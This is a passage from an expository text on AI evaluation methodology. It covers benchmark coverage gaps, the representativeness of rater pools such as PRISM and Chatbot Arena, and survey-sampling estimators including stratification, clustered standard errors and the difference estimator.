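Reweighting can change the balance among the occupations in the benchmark. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the 220 public tasks to compare the economic value of AI work with the energy it consumes. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so without weights they would all count equally. Zeinali and colleagues instead weighted the results by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of employment in its sector. They call the result a "GDP-weighted benchmark portfolio", which is accurate because it still excludes occupations missing from the benchmark, such as bricklaying. They note that nobody has tested whether their estimates hold beyond the benchmark.

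GDPval's experts also had to write their tasks. People who write prompts by hand can include only what occurs to them, and they tend to supply context that a colleague would need but busy users often leave out. Language models can write prompts far more cheaply, but questions drawn from a set of documents cover only what the documents cover.

### Comparing benchmarks with use

The questions in ClimaQA, a benchmark on climate change, are narrow. Language models generated them from textbooks, and experts checked a subset of 540. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares ClimaQA with about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots. Those questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a French service for climate questions.

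The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than among users' questions. ClimaQA had almost nothing on climate policy or the move to cleaner energy, which users often asked about. About 60% of its questions asked the model to look up a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. ClimaQA also has overcoverage, since many of its questions are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank, formats that people rarely use when seeking information.

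Weighting ClimaQA by topic would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that differences remained in what people wanted and in the form of answer they expected, even when they looked only at atmospheric science. A developer would need to add new kinds of question as well as change the balance of topics. The study examined only one benchmark, so it doesn't establish that climate benchmarks in general have these gaps.

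Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for gaps in benchmark coverage across many subjects. They used a survey of Danish workers to identify six things people use language models for, and checked the list against data on four million prompts to the chatbot Claude. They then focused on the 100 most common work tasks, which accounted for just over half of the prompts. Among these, tasks that involved reviewing work, such as finding errors and suggesting improvements, made up 58.9% of use, and tasks that involved structuring data, such as reformatting a list of references, made up 4.0%. Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for either.

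The gap in benchmarks for reviewing work is probably smaller than it looks, because Miller and Tang let a work task count under several capabilities but assigned each benchmark only to the one it most directly tests. For example, they counted correcting software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but counted SWE-bench, which has models fix faults in real software, only as technical assistance. Existing benchmarks therefore test some reviewing of code, though they may still miss the reviewing of emails and essays.

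Evaluation tasks can also be compared with employment statistics, which don't depend on chat logs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks concentrated on programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work. This comparison is a good test of whether benchmarks cover the labour market, but it can't show what people currently ask agents to do.

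#### Looking for gaps inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, rather than a list of topics or a chat log, to search for content missing from benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another model labels each feature with the concept it seems to represent, such as cooking times in recipes. The researchers ran the benchmark questions through the language model and measured how strongly each concept was active.

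In a suite of ten benchmarks, 314 concepts, or about 1%, were missing. One was an assistant explaining why it needs more information, which matters for the vague requests that GDPval leaves out. In a separate analysis, compilers and computer security were among the least represented concepts in SWE-bench. None of the 12 software projects behind SWE-bench is a compiler or a security tool, which is some evidence that the method finds real gaps.

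Individual benchmarks had much larger gaps than the suite, and all but one missed at least 30% of the concepts. But an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover football or recipes. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, it marked only 5% to 35% of the concepts as relevant to any one benchmark. The method can't detect concepts that the model itself doesn't represent. It also doesn't measure how often users need each concept, so it can help identify what to add to a test but can't provide the U in the bias formula.

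#### Opt-in logs as the standard of comparison

The chat logs used as the standard in these comparisons are themselves opt-in. The Claude prompts come from people who chose one company's product, and Miller and Tang point out that this group leans towards software developers. In a survey they cite, 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, yet nearly two-thirds of the most common uses in the Claude data involve technical assistance. One possible reason is that developers send more prompts per person, in which case the logs may accurately show what prompts are sent while misrepresenting who uses AI.

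Liu and colleagues found that the topics in their three sets of user questions were very similar, and took this as a sign that the questions represent real use. The similarity makes it less likely that the topics reflect the quirks of a single website. But the sets could be similar and still misrepresent real use if they all leave out the same people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their users may be self-selected and are mostly English speakers.

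### How use differs by country

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied people whom English-language logs tend to miss. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations, depending on the country. Across the whole sample, work accounted for 20.8% and coursework for 19.6%.

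The subjects varied considerably:

| Country | Prominent subjects |
|---|---|
| India | Health and wellness (8.0% of conversations), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | Current affairs (7.0%), religious questions |
| Brazil | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection and emotional conversations (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | Translation between Urdu and English (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%), religious questions |

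A test made only of work tasks would leave out about four-fifths of these conversations. With U at 0.8, every ten points of difference between the model's performance on work and on everything else would shift the score by eight points. A developer could add prompts on other subjects, but broad categories might hide gaps. For example, OpenAI's own classification of ChatGPT use, which the researchers also applied, has a "practical guidance" group that can include questions about symptoms and about religious practice. A test could match the size of that group exactly and contain no religious questions.

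These percentages are not estimates for the four countries, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs. That probably helps explain why earning money online is so common among the participants. In India 77% of participants were men and the median age was 25, while in Brazil 55% were women and the median age was 32. Some of the contrast between the two countries may therefore come from who joined the study. The data still show that these uses exist, so a developer who finds none of them in a test intended for these countries has found a gap in the test, even without knowing its exact size.

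### Benchmarks for hard skills

Benchmark designers can reply that they never intended to represent typical use. A test of advanced mathematics is meant to measure that skill, and adding recipe requests in proportion to their popularity would make it a worse test. Most users' requests may also be too easy to show differences between the best models.

The reply is sound, but it still needs a target population, which is now all the tasks that call for the skill. A benchmark can cover those tasks badly too. SWE-bench, for example, contains only changes to Python projects that automated tests can check. A high score is good evidence that a model can make that kind of change, but weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in another programming language.

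How much coverage matters also depends on the conclusion. A single prompt, however unusual, is enough to show that a model can solve a particular hard problem without help, or that it can be made to give dangerous instructions. But if a safety tester finds no prompt that produces dangerous instructions, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. The model might still give such instructions in a language or on a task that the test leaves out.

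Developers need evidence from everyday tasks before concluding, as they often want to, that a model which does better on hard tasks will also do better in everyday use. That may be true on the whole, since many tasks draw on the same abilities, but even within GDPval the models' ranking depended on the format of the work. GPT-5 did best when the answer was plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. A company that tested only plain text could have chosen the weaker model for preparing its presentations.

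## Coverage of people in feedback pools

The people who rate a model's responses also come from a frame, so the coverage formula applies to them as it does to prompts. Suppose 60% of a model's users could join a company's pool of raters. If 70% of those users prefer short answers, compared with 40% of the users who couldn't join, the pool overstates the preference for short answers by 12 percentage points.

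| Pool | Who can enter | Who cannot or does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted labellers | People a developer or its supplier hires, often after a test | Anyone who does not apply or does not pass |
| Crowdwork platform | Registered workers who meet a study's conditions and accept the pay | People who do not do small paid jobs online |
| Survey panel | People who have agreed to answer a polling company's surveys | People who do not join panels |
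| Comparison site | Anyone who visits and votes | People who have not heard of the site or have no interest in comparing models |
| Product users | Customers who rate responses in their own conversations | Former customers, and people the product affects who never use it |

People select themselves into all of these pools, by applying for a job, opening an account or visiting a website.

### Contracted labellers

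*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) brings together what several early projects reported about their raters. One was InstructGPT (2022), a predecessor of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on comparisons made by about 40 contractors. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 14 were under 35, none was 65 or over, and 17 had a university degree. About 44% came from the Philippines or Bangladesh and 17% from the United States. Because the other 21 or so did not answer, people under 35 could have made up anywhere from 35% to 88% of the pool.

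Forty people are too few to represent a large population precisely. Even if a developer chose them at random, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 15 percentage points.

It is also unclear how far the contractors were expressing their own preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined their feedback into a single reward signal. The make-up of the pool matters most where such criteria leave room for judgement, such as whether a joke about religion is harmful.

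Other early pools were even narrower. For one of Anthropic's first assistants, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, and none was over 54.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that companies still disclose little about how they align their models. Meta gave more detail than most when it released Community Alignment, a public dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). A data-labelling platform supplied 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and went through training and attention checks. The raters for this research dataset may differ from those behind Meta's products.

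### PRISM and its census-matched samples

PRISM drew on a larger and more varied pool than the early projects. Its 1,500 participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. A participant typed an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. Participants were instructed to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial, so the prompts are more contentious than those in everyday use.

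All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer, which ruled out anyone who goes online only by phone. Kirk and colleagues also screened for people living in the country where they were born, to avoid a sample full of expatriates.

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, the figure widely quoted for the dataset, but they lived in only 38, and nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The dataset records no residents of China or of the four countries where Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories (India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan). Kirk and colleagues set quotas to balance the world's regions, but they could recruit only from the workers Prolific had. All 6,584 of its eligible workers in Africa, for example, were in South Africa.

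#### What "census-representative" means

The term "census-representative" applies only to PRISM's UK and US samples. Prolific matched these samples to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. It matched each characteristic separately, so a sample could have the right shares of women and of people over 65 even if nearly everyone over 65 in it was a man.

The match was also only approximate. When places for a group such as the over-65s fill slowly, Prolific offers them to other people. Cyberattacks on the study's website interrupted some participants, who finished only after Prolific had replaced them. The US sample ended up with too many white and middle-aged people.

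Kirk and colleagues then tried to match the combinations by resampling from the participants they had. This reduced the samples to 243 people for the UK and 230 for the US, and they still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The UK sample had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many white people. Some combinations were impossible to match, because there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add, and the proportional quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 in a sample of 300 was 0.83, less than one person.

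"Representative" here means that a sample roughly resembles the British or American public on three characteristics. The sample may not match the public on education, income or politics, which Kirk and colleagues suggest that future studies control. It is also not a probability sample, because nobody knows a resident's chance of being on Prolific and taking the job. A developer could reasonably use these samples to check whether a result holds when the balance of ages changes, but would need further assumptions to calculate a margin of error for public opinion. Zhang and colleagues balanced part of Community Alignment on the same three characteristics and deliberately avoided calling it representative.

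### Chatbot Arena as a sample

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is an opt-in sample of both people and prompts, because people choose whether to visit and what to ask. A high score means that these visitors judge the model to do well on their own requests.

Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena and to ratings from PRISM. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, while some open models, such as zephyr-7b, ranked significantly higher. The differences could come from the prompts, the people or their incentives, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Arena's prompts lean towards coding and other tasks, while PRISM's lean towards controversial topics. Arena relies on volunteers, whereas PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour.

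The mix of prompts can also change when the site changes its design. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and those votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. The new votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they come from prompts that are longer, harder and more often about coding, so the rankings now estimate performance on a somewhat different mix of prompts.

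#### Unequal sampling of models

The site also has to sample AI models, because each visitor sees only two at a time. It scores them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. The gap between two strengths determines how likely one AI model is to beat the other. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, showing an AI model more often makes its score more precise but not higher.

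In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the site's practices nevertheless favoured a few large companies. They examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, as the paper discloses. Arena published a point-by-point reply and has since changed its policy in some respects.

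| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4; companies could publish only the best score | Any company may test several variants, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive | Several variants still allowed; scores stay preliminary until enough votes arrive after release |
| How often models appear | Up to 34% a day for Google or OpenAI, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI | The best models appear more often to improve visitors' experience | Usually equal chances, with adjustments; the scoring reweights for them |
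| Retired models | 205 retired without notice, against 47 on the official list | Arena would mark retired models clearly | A public list of retired models |
| Access to data | Google received about 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4% | Open models appear in 40.9% of comparisons | Companies still receive conversations from their private tests |

Private testing raises scores because companies can select the variant that scored highest. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average, purely by chance. Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and is right that it shrinks as new votes arrive. Labelling early scores as preliminary warns readers about this inflation. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private result and to cap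 the number of variants, for example at three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires neither.

The two sides' figures for open models are similar once Singh and colleagues' two categories are combined. They estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with only their weights public received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. Arena's figure was 40.9%.

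Access to data matters because a company can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the live site. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how much a model can gain on prompts from one source by training on data from that source. The gain may be smaller for users who ask about other things.

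Retiring models can also distort scores. If visitors send harder prompts after a model is retired, its score reflects easier prompts than its successors' scores do, and the Bradley–Terry model does not adjust for this.

According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for how often models are chosen because Arena sets each model's probability of being chosen. Arena doesn't know each person's probability of visiting the site, so it cannot use the same method to estimate the public's preferences from those of its visitors.

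### Preferences that no response expresses

Even in a perfect sample of the public, raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the reward model gets no evidence that a religious reply would have been better.

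To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of Community Alignment's five countries. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the United States sample also matched on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses. One response was a model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between.

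Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. A person's score on a scale was the average of their choices, from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression).

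People's scores centred on the balanced responses and spread widely in both directions. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had an LLM judge place the answers on the same scales. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores in the region the models covered. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

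Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance. If the two scales appeared equally often, each person's score on a scale comes from about seven choices at most, so someone choosing at random would often score well away from the middle. But chance doesn't explain why nearly all the models fell on the same side. The 41% is best read as a sign that the models cover a limited range of values. It doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' answers.

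#### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate the responses for a comparison independently. If each response has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four has only a 15% chance of including at least one that does. Zhang and colleagues found that this chance averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. They asked a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" at once. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose to 53%.

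The researchers also tested whether models could learn a preference from such sets. They took PRISM's prompts, had an LLM judge choose the responses closest to a given value, and fine-tuned models on those choices. With independently generated responses, even from PRISM's 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, according to the judge. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

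Because the same judge stood in for the raters and scored the outcome, the experiment shows that training can learn a value from more varied responses, but not that real users liked the results better. Asking for responses with diverse values may also miss other differences between people. In PRISM's survey, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people wanted AI to behave like a human and others rejected the idea. Raters could not express that disagreement by choosing among four responses with different values but the same chatty manner.

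### The Global Representativeness Index

A developer who has recruited raters may want to know how closely they resemble the target population. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a single number for this. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the sample and qᵢ of the population, the index is

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The index runs from 0, when the sample and the population have no groups in common, to 1, when each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. Subtracting the index from 1 gives the share of the sample that would have to move to other groups for a perfect match.

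In PRISM, about 50% of participants were aged 18 to 34, 30% were 35 to 54, and 20% were 55 or over. If a model's users were split 30%, 35% and 35% across the same age groups, the differences would be 20, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20 points, so the index would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

The score depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the population. Hadfield and Konya calculated it for seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants in each round. The average score was 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. There were 2,699 such combinations, so even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79. Readers therefore need the list of groups to interpret a sample's score.

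A high GRI also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If the raters in each group are typical of that group, the error in an estimated share is at most (1 − GRI) times the gap in support between the most and least supportive groups. With a GRI of 0.80 and support ranging from 40% to 60% across age groups, the error cannot exceed 4 points. But people who sign up to rate chatbots may like chatbots more than other people their age do. If support among raters is 15 points too high in every age group, the estimate will be 15 points too high even with a GRI of 1. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge this limit and note that a sample with a low GRI can still give unbiased estimates after suitable weighting.

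### How far demographics predict ratings

Matching raters on demographics helps only if demographic groups have different preferences. PRISM offers some evidence that they do. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than overall, llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, only 60 participants came from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings, so some of these shifts may be noise.

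There is firmer evidence that different groups tend to ask about different things. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and women discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between personal characteristics and topics, controlling for the type of conversation, and found that 11% were significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce about 1%. The make-up of a pool can therefore affect its results by changing which prompts are asked, even if every group would rate the same responses alike.

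The YouGov survey, by contrast, found little link between nationality and ratings. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but their distributions were similar across countries. This is surprising because the two scales separate countries well in World Values Survey answers about God, abortion or national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their everyday, non-political prompts may explain the similarity. Their samples were far larger than PRISM's regional groups, so this is good evidence that country predicts little about such choices. It leaves open whether age, religion or politics predicts them, and whether country matters for more divisive prompts.

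A group difference can be real but account for very little of the variation between people. Suppose 750 younger raters give a response 64 out of 100 on average and 750 older raters give it 60, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet age explains only 1% of the variance in ratings. If 70% of the pool were young but the population were evenly split, the average rating would be off by just 0.8 points.

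A developer can check existing ratings for such differences before paying for a closer demographic match. If age groups rate the responses almost identically, a better balance of ages will hardly change the result, and the money may be better spent on reaching people the pool excludes, such as those who speak no English. The existing ratings don't include these people, so the developer has to recruit some of them to find out whether their preferences differ.

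## Random selection, stratification and estimation

Developers have little control over who signs up to rate responses, but they can usually decide which prompts to run and which logged conversations to grade. Running prompts and grading conversations both cost money. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a figure of $9,337 in fees for running one language model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. For conversations already logged, the remaining cost is paying people to review them. A developer with 100,000 logged conversations and the money to grade 1,000 has to decide how to pick the 1,000 and how to use their grades to make an estimate for all 100,000.

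### The argument for probability sampling

The case for picking them at random has five steps:

1. The developer draws the sample by a random procedure that gives every unit in the frame a known, nonzero chance of selection.
2. Each unit has a fixed result, such as a pass or a fail, whether or not anyone grades it. The draw is therefore the only source of chance.
3. Dividing each sampled result by its unit's chance of selection makes every unit in the frame contribute exactly its own value, on average over all the samples the procedure could produce.
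4. The average of the estimates over all those samples therefore equals the true value for the frame, so the estimate is unbiased.
5. The same chances determine the standard error, which is how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to another. The developer can work it out from the single sample in hand. In large samples the estimates are roughly normally distributed, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side contains the true value about 95% of the time.

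The estimate is unbiased even if the developer has badly misunderstood what makes a prompt hard, because no step requires a theory of why some prompts fail.

Horvitz and Thompson's estimator of the total is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled units, where yᵢ is unit i's result and πᵢ is its chance of selection. Dividing this total by N, the number of units in the frame, gives the estimated mean.

An example with three conversations shows why this works. Suppose they contain 1, 3 and 8 errors, for a total of 12. The developer can review only one and draws it with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing the errors in the drawn conversation by its chance of selection gives an estimated total of 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 for the first, 3 ÷ 1/4 = 12 for the second and 8 ÷ 1/4 = 32 for the third. Weighted by how often each occurs, these estimates average 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 12 + 1/4 × 32 = 12, the true total. Each conversation's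 chance appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so it cancels. If the developer ignored the chances and tripled the errors in the drawn conversation, the estimate would average 9.75. If the third conversation had no chance of selection, dividing by the chances would give an average of 4, and no weighting could recover the eight missing errors.

The single estimates of 2 and 32 are both far from 12. If the chances of selection were proportional to the errors (1/12, 3/12 and 8/12), every estimate would be exactly 12. Nobody knows the errors in advance, but setting the chances using a good guess about where they are makes the estimate more precise, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the guess is bad. Most of the methods below use guesses this way.

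Each premise can fail in practice. Kawano and colleagues note that in live traffic, the conversations that reach a human reviewer are often ones that drew a complaint or a flag. Their chances of selection are unknown, so the developer cannot divide by them, and grading more of these conversations does not remove the bias. The second premise suits logged conversations, whose responses no longer change. If the developer runs the prompts afresh, the fixed quantity is each prompt's probability of passing, and variation between runs adds to the variation from sampling.

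The fifth step needs a reasonably large sample. If 20 randomly drawn prompts all pass, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that fails 10% of the time would pass all 20 in about one sample out of eight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

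A random sample can still be lopsided. If 5% of traffic is agentic, a simple random sample of 1,000 tasks, in which every set of 1,000 is equally likely to be chosen, will contain 50 agentic tasks on average but could easily contain 37 or 63. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the number of tasks of each type in advance, then choosing tasks at random within each type.

### Stratification

Stratification divides the frame into groups, called strata, and samples separately within each. Suppose a chatbot's traffic has three strata, and the developer can pay for 1,000 labels (human grades).

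| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 80% | 1% | 800 | 534 |
| Coding | 15% | 10% | 150 | 302 |
| Agentic tasks | 5% | 40% | 50 | 164 |

The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.3%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would estimate it with a standard error of 0.64 percentage points.

In a stratified sample, the developer multiplies each stratum's observed failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. If stratum h has share Wₕ, failure rate pₕ and nₕ labels, the variance of this estimate is the sum of Wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ. Proportional allocation divides the labels among strata according to their shares of traffic. This lowers the standard error to 0.58 points because the number of agentic tasks no longer varies by chance. The reduction is modest because about 81% of the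 variance comes from differences between prompts in the same stratum, which proportional allocation does not reduce.

Neyman allocation minimizes the variance by making nₕ proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.49 for an agentic task and 0.10 for a simple question. Because results on agentic tasks vary more, those tasks get 164 labels instead of 50. The standard error falls to 0.47 points, and a simple random sample would need about 1,850 labels to match it. About 10% of the prompts in this sample would fail, so the developer has to weight the strata by their traffic shares to recover the overall failure rate of 4.3%.

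Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the developer is trying to estimate. If the developer guesses 1% for agentic tasks and is right about the rest, those tasks get only about 38 labels and the standard error is 0.56 points, slightly better than under proportional allocation. If the developer also guesses 10% for simple questions, the labels are split 828, 155 and 17, and the standard error rises to 0.75 points, worse than without stratification. The estimate is unbiased in both cases because its weights come from the traffic shares, not the guesses, but wrong traffic shares would bias it.

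Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested these designs on an image classifier. They grouped images into ten strata by how likely the classifier was predicted to be right about each one. Stratified sampling reached a given precision with about a tenth of the labels on one dataset and a fifth on another, but needed just as many on a third, where the predictions hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset it assigned too few labels to images that the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, although the classifier's results on those images varied considerably.

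Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation as the default. When the strata are large, its variance is never higher than that of simple random sampling, even if the developer chose the strata poorly. They suggest Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. For example, the model should be right on about 90% of the images it is predicted to have a 90% chance of getting right.

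AI researchers also use "stratified" for designs that don't sample from a population. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses language models to write test questions for a set of categories, such as combinations of topic and difficulty, with a guaranteed minimum in each. As with equal numbers of prompts per hazard category, the unweighted average can be far from the rate in real traffic. For the chatbot above, it would be 17% instead of 4.3%.

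### Clustering

Samples often come in clusters, such as a dozen questions about one passage. If the model misreads the passage, it may get every question wrong, so a thousand such questions contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. When each cluster has m units and any two results from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that of a simple random sample of the same size.

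Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in related groups. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. The evaluator then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the usual variance of the average score. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would be equally precise.

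| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics, each problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but gives a more precise estimate of the model's general skill. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that clustered standard errors also fail when an evaluation is small, so they do not give reliable error bars for a benchmark with only a few passages.

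Ratings cluster by person. PRISM's 68,371 ratings came from only 1,396 people, about 49 each. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 11,800. More ratings from the same people could never raise it above 1,396 ÷ 0.1 = 13,960, so a developer who wants to learn about people outside the sample should recruit more raters.

Whether clustering matters depends on how the developer draws the sample and which population the claim covers. A developer who draws individual ratings at random from PRISM to estimate the average of all 68,371 ratings can use the ordinary formula. But if the developer wants to generalize to people outside PRISM, the sample consists of 1,396 clusters.

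When two models answer the same questions, a positive correlation between their scores makes the estimated difference more precise. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1 point. If the scores were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 1.41 points. But the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and if the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is only 1 point. Miller therefore advises evaluators to subtract the two scores question by question before computing a standard error, which requires no extra data.

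### The difference estimator

The same subtraction can make a single model's score more precise if the developer has a prediction of every grade. An LLM judge can cheaply score all 100,000 conversations in the log, but its grades may be systematically wrong. Human grades are more trustworthy, but the developer can afford only a few hundred.

Let fᵢ be the judge's grade for conversation i and yᵢ the grade a human would give. Over the whole log, the average of y equals the average of f plus the average of y − f. This holds for any predictions, good or bad. The developer knows the average of f exactly, because the judge has scored everything, and needs the human labels only to estimate the average error. For a simple random sample of n conversations, this gives the difference estimator:

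average of fᵢ over all N conversations + average of (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n labelled ones

Suppose the judge marks 6% of the 100,000 conversations as failures, and people grade a random 500. The people mark 20 of these as failures and the judge marks 28, with 18 in common. The failure rate in the sample is 4.0% by the human grades and 5.6% by the judge's, so the judge's rate is 1.6 points too high. The estimate for the whole log is 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4%.

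With the human labels alone, the standard error would be 0.88 points. The difference estimator reduces it to 0.69 because its variance depends on the errors y − f, and the judge's labels differ from the human labels in only 12 of the 500 cases. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 810 human labels.

In 2023, machine-learning researchers introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining many model predictions with a few trusted labels. Fogliato and colleagues pointed out a year later that, when used to estimate an average, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey sampling. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical and traces the estimator to survey research from 1976. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also makes the connection, but notes that the newer literature covers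 many quantities besides averages, such as regression coefficients.

Survey statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually interpret the interval differently, as Mozer explains. Survey statisticians treat the log as a finite population, so the judge's average over it is a known constant. Researchers using prediction-powered inference normally treat the log as a sample from a wider process, so the judge's average is uncertain too. With 100,000 conversations and 500 labels, the two intervals are almost the same width. If the judge has scored only a few thousand conversations, the developer has to choose which interval to use.

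#### When the correction makes things worse

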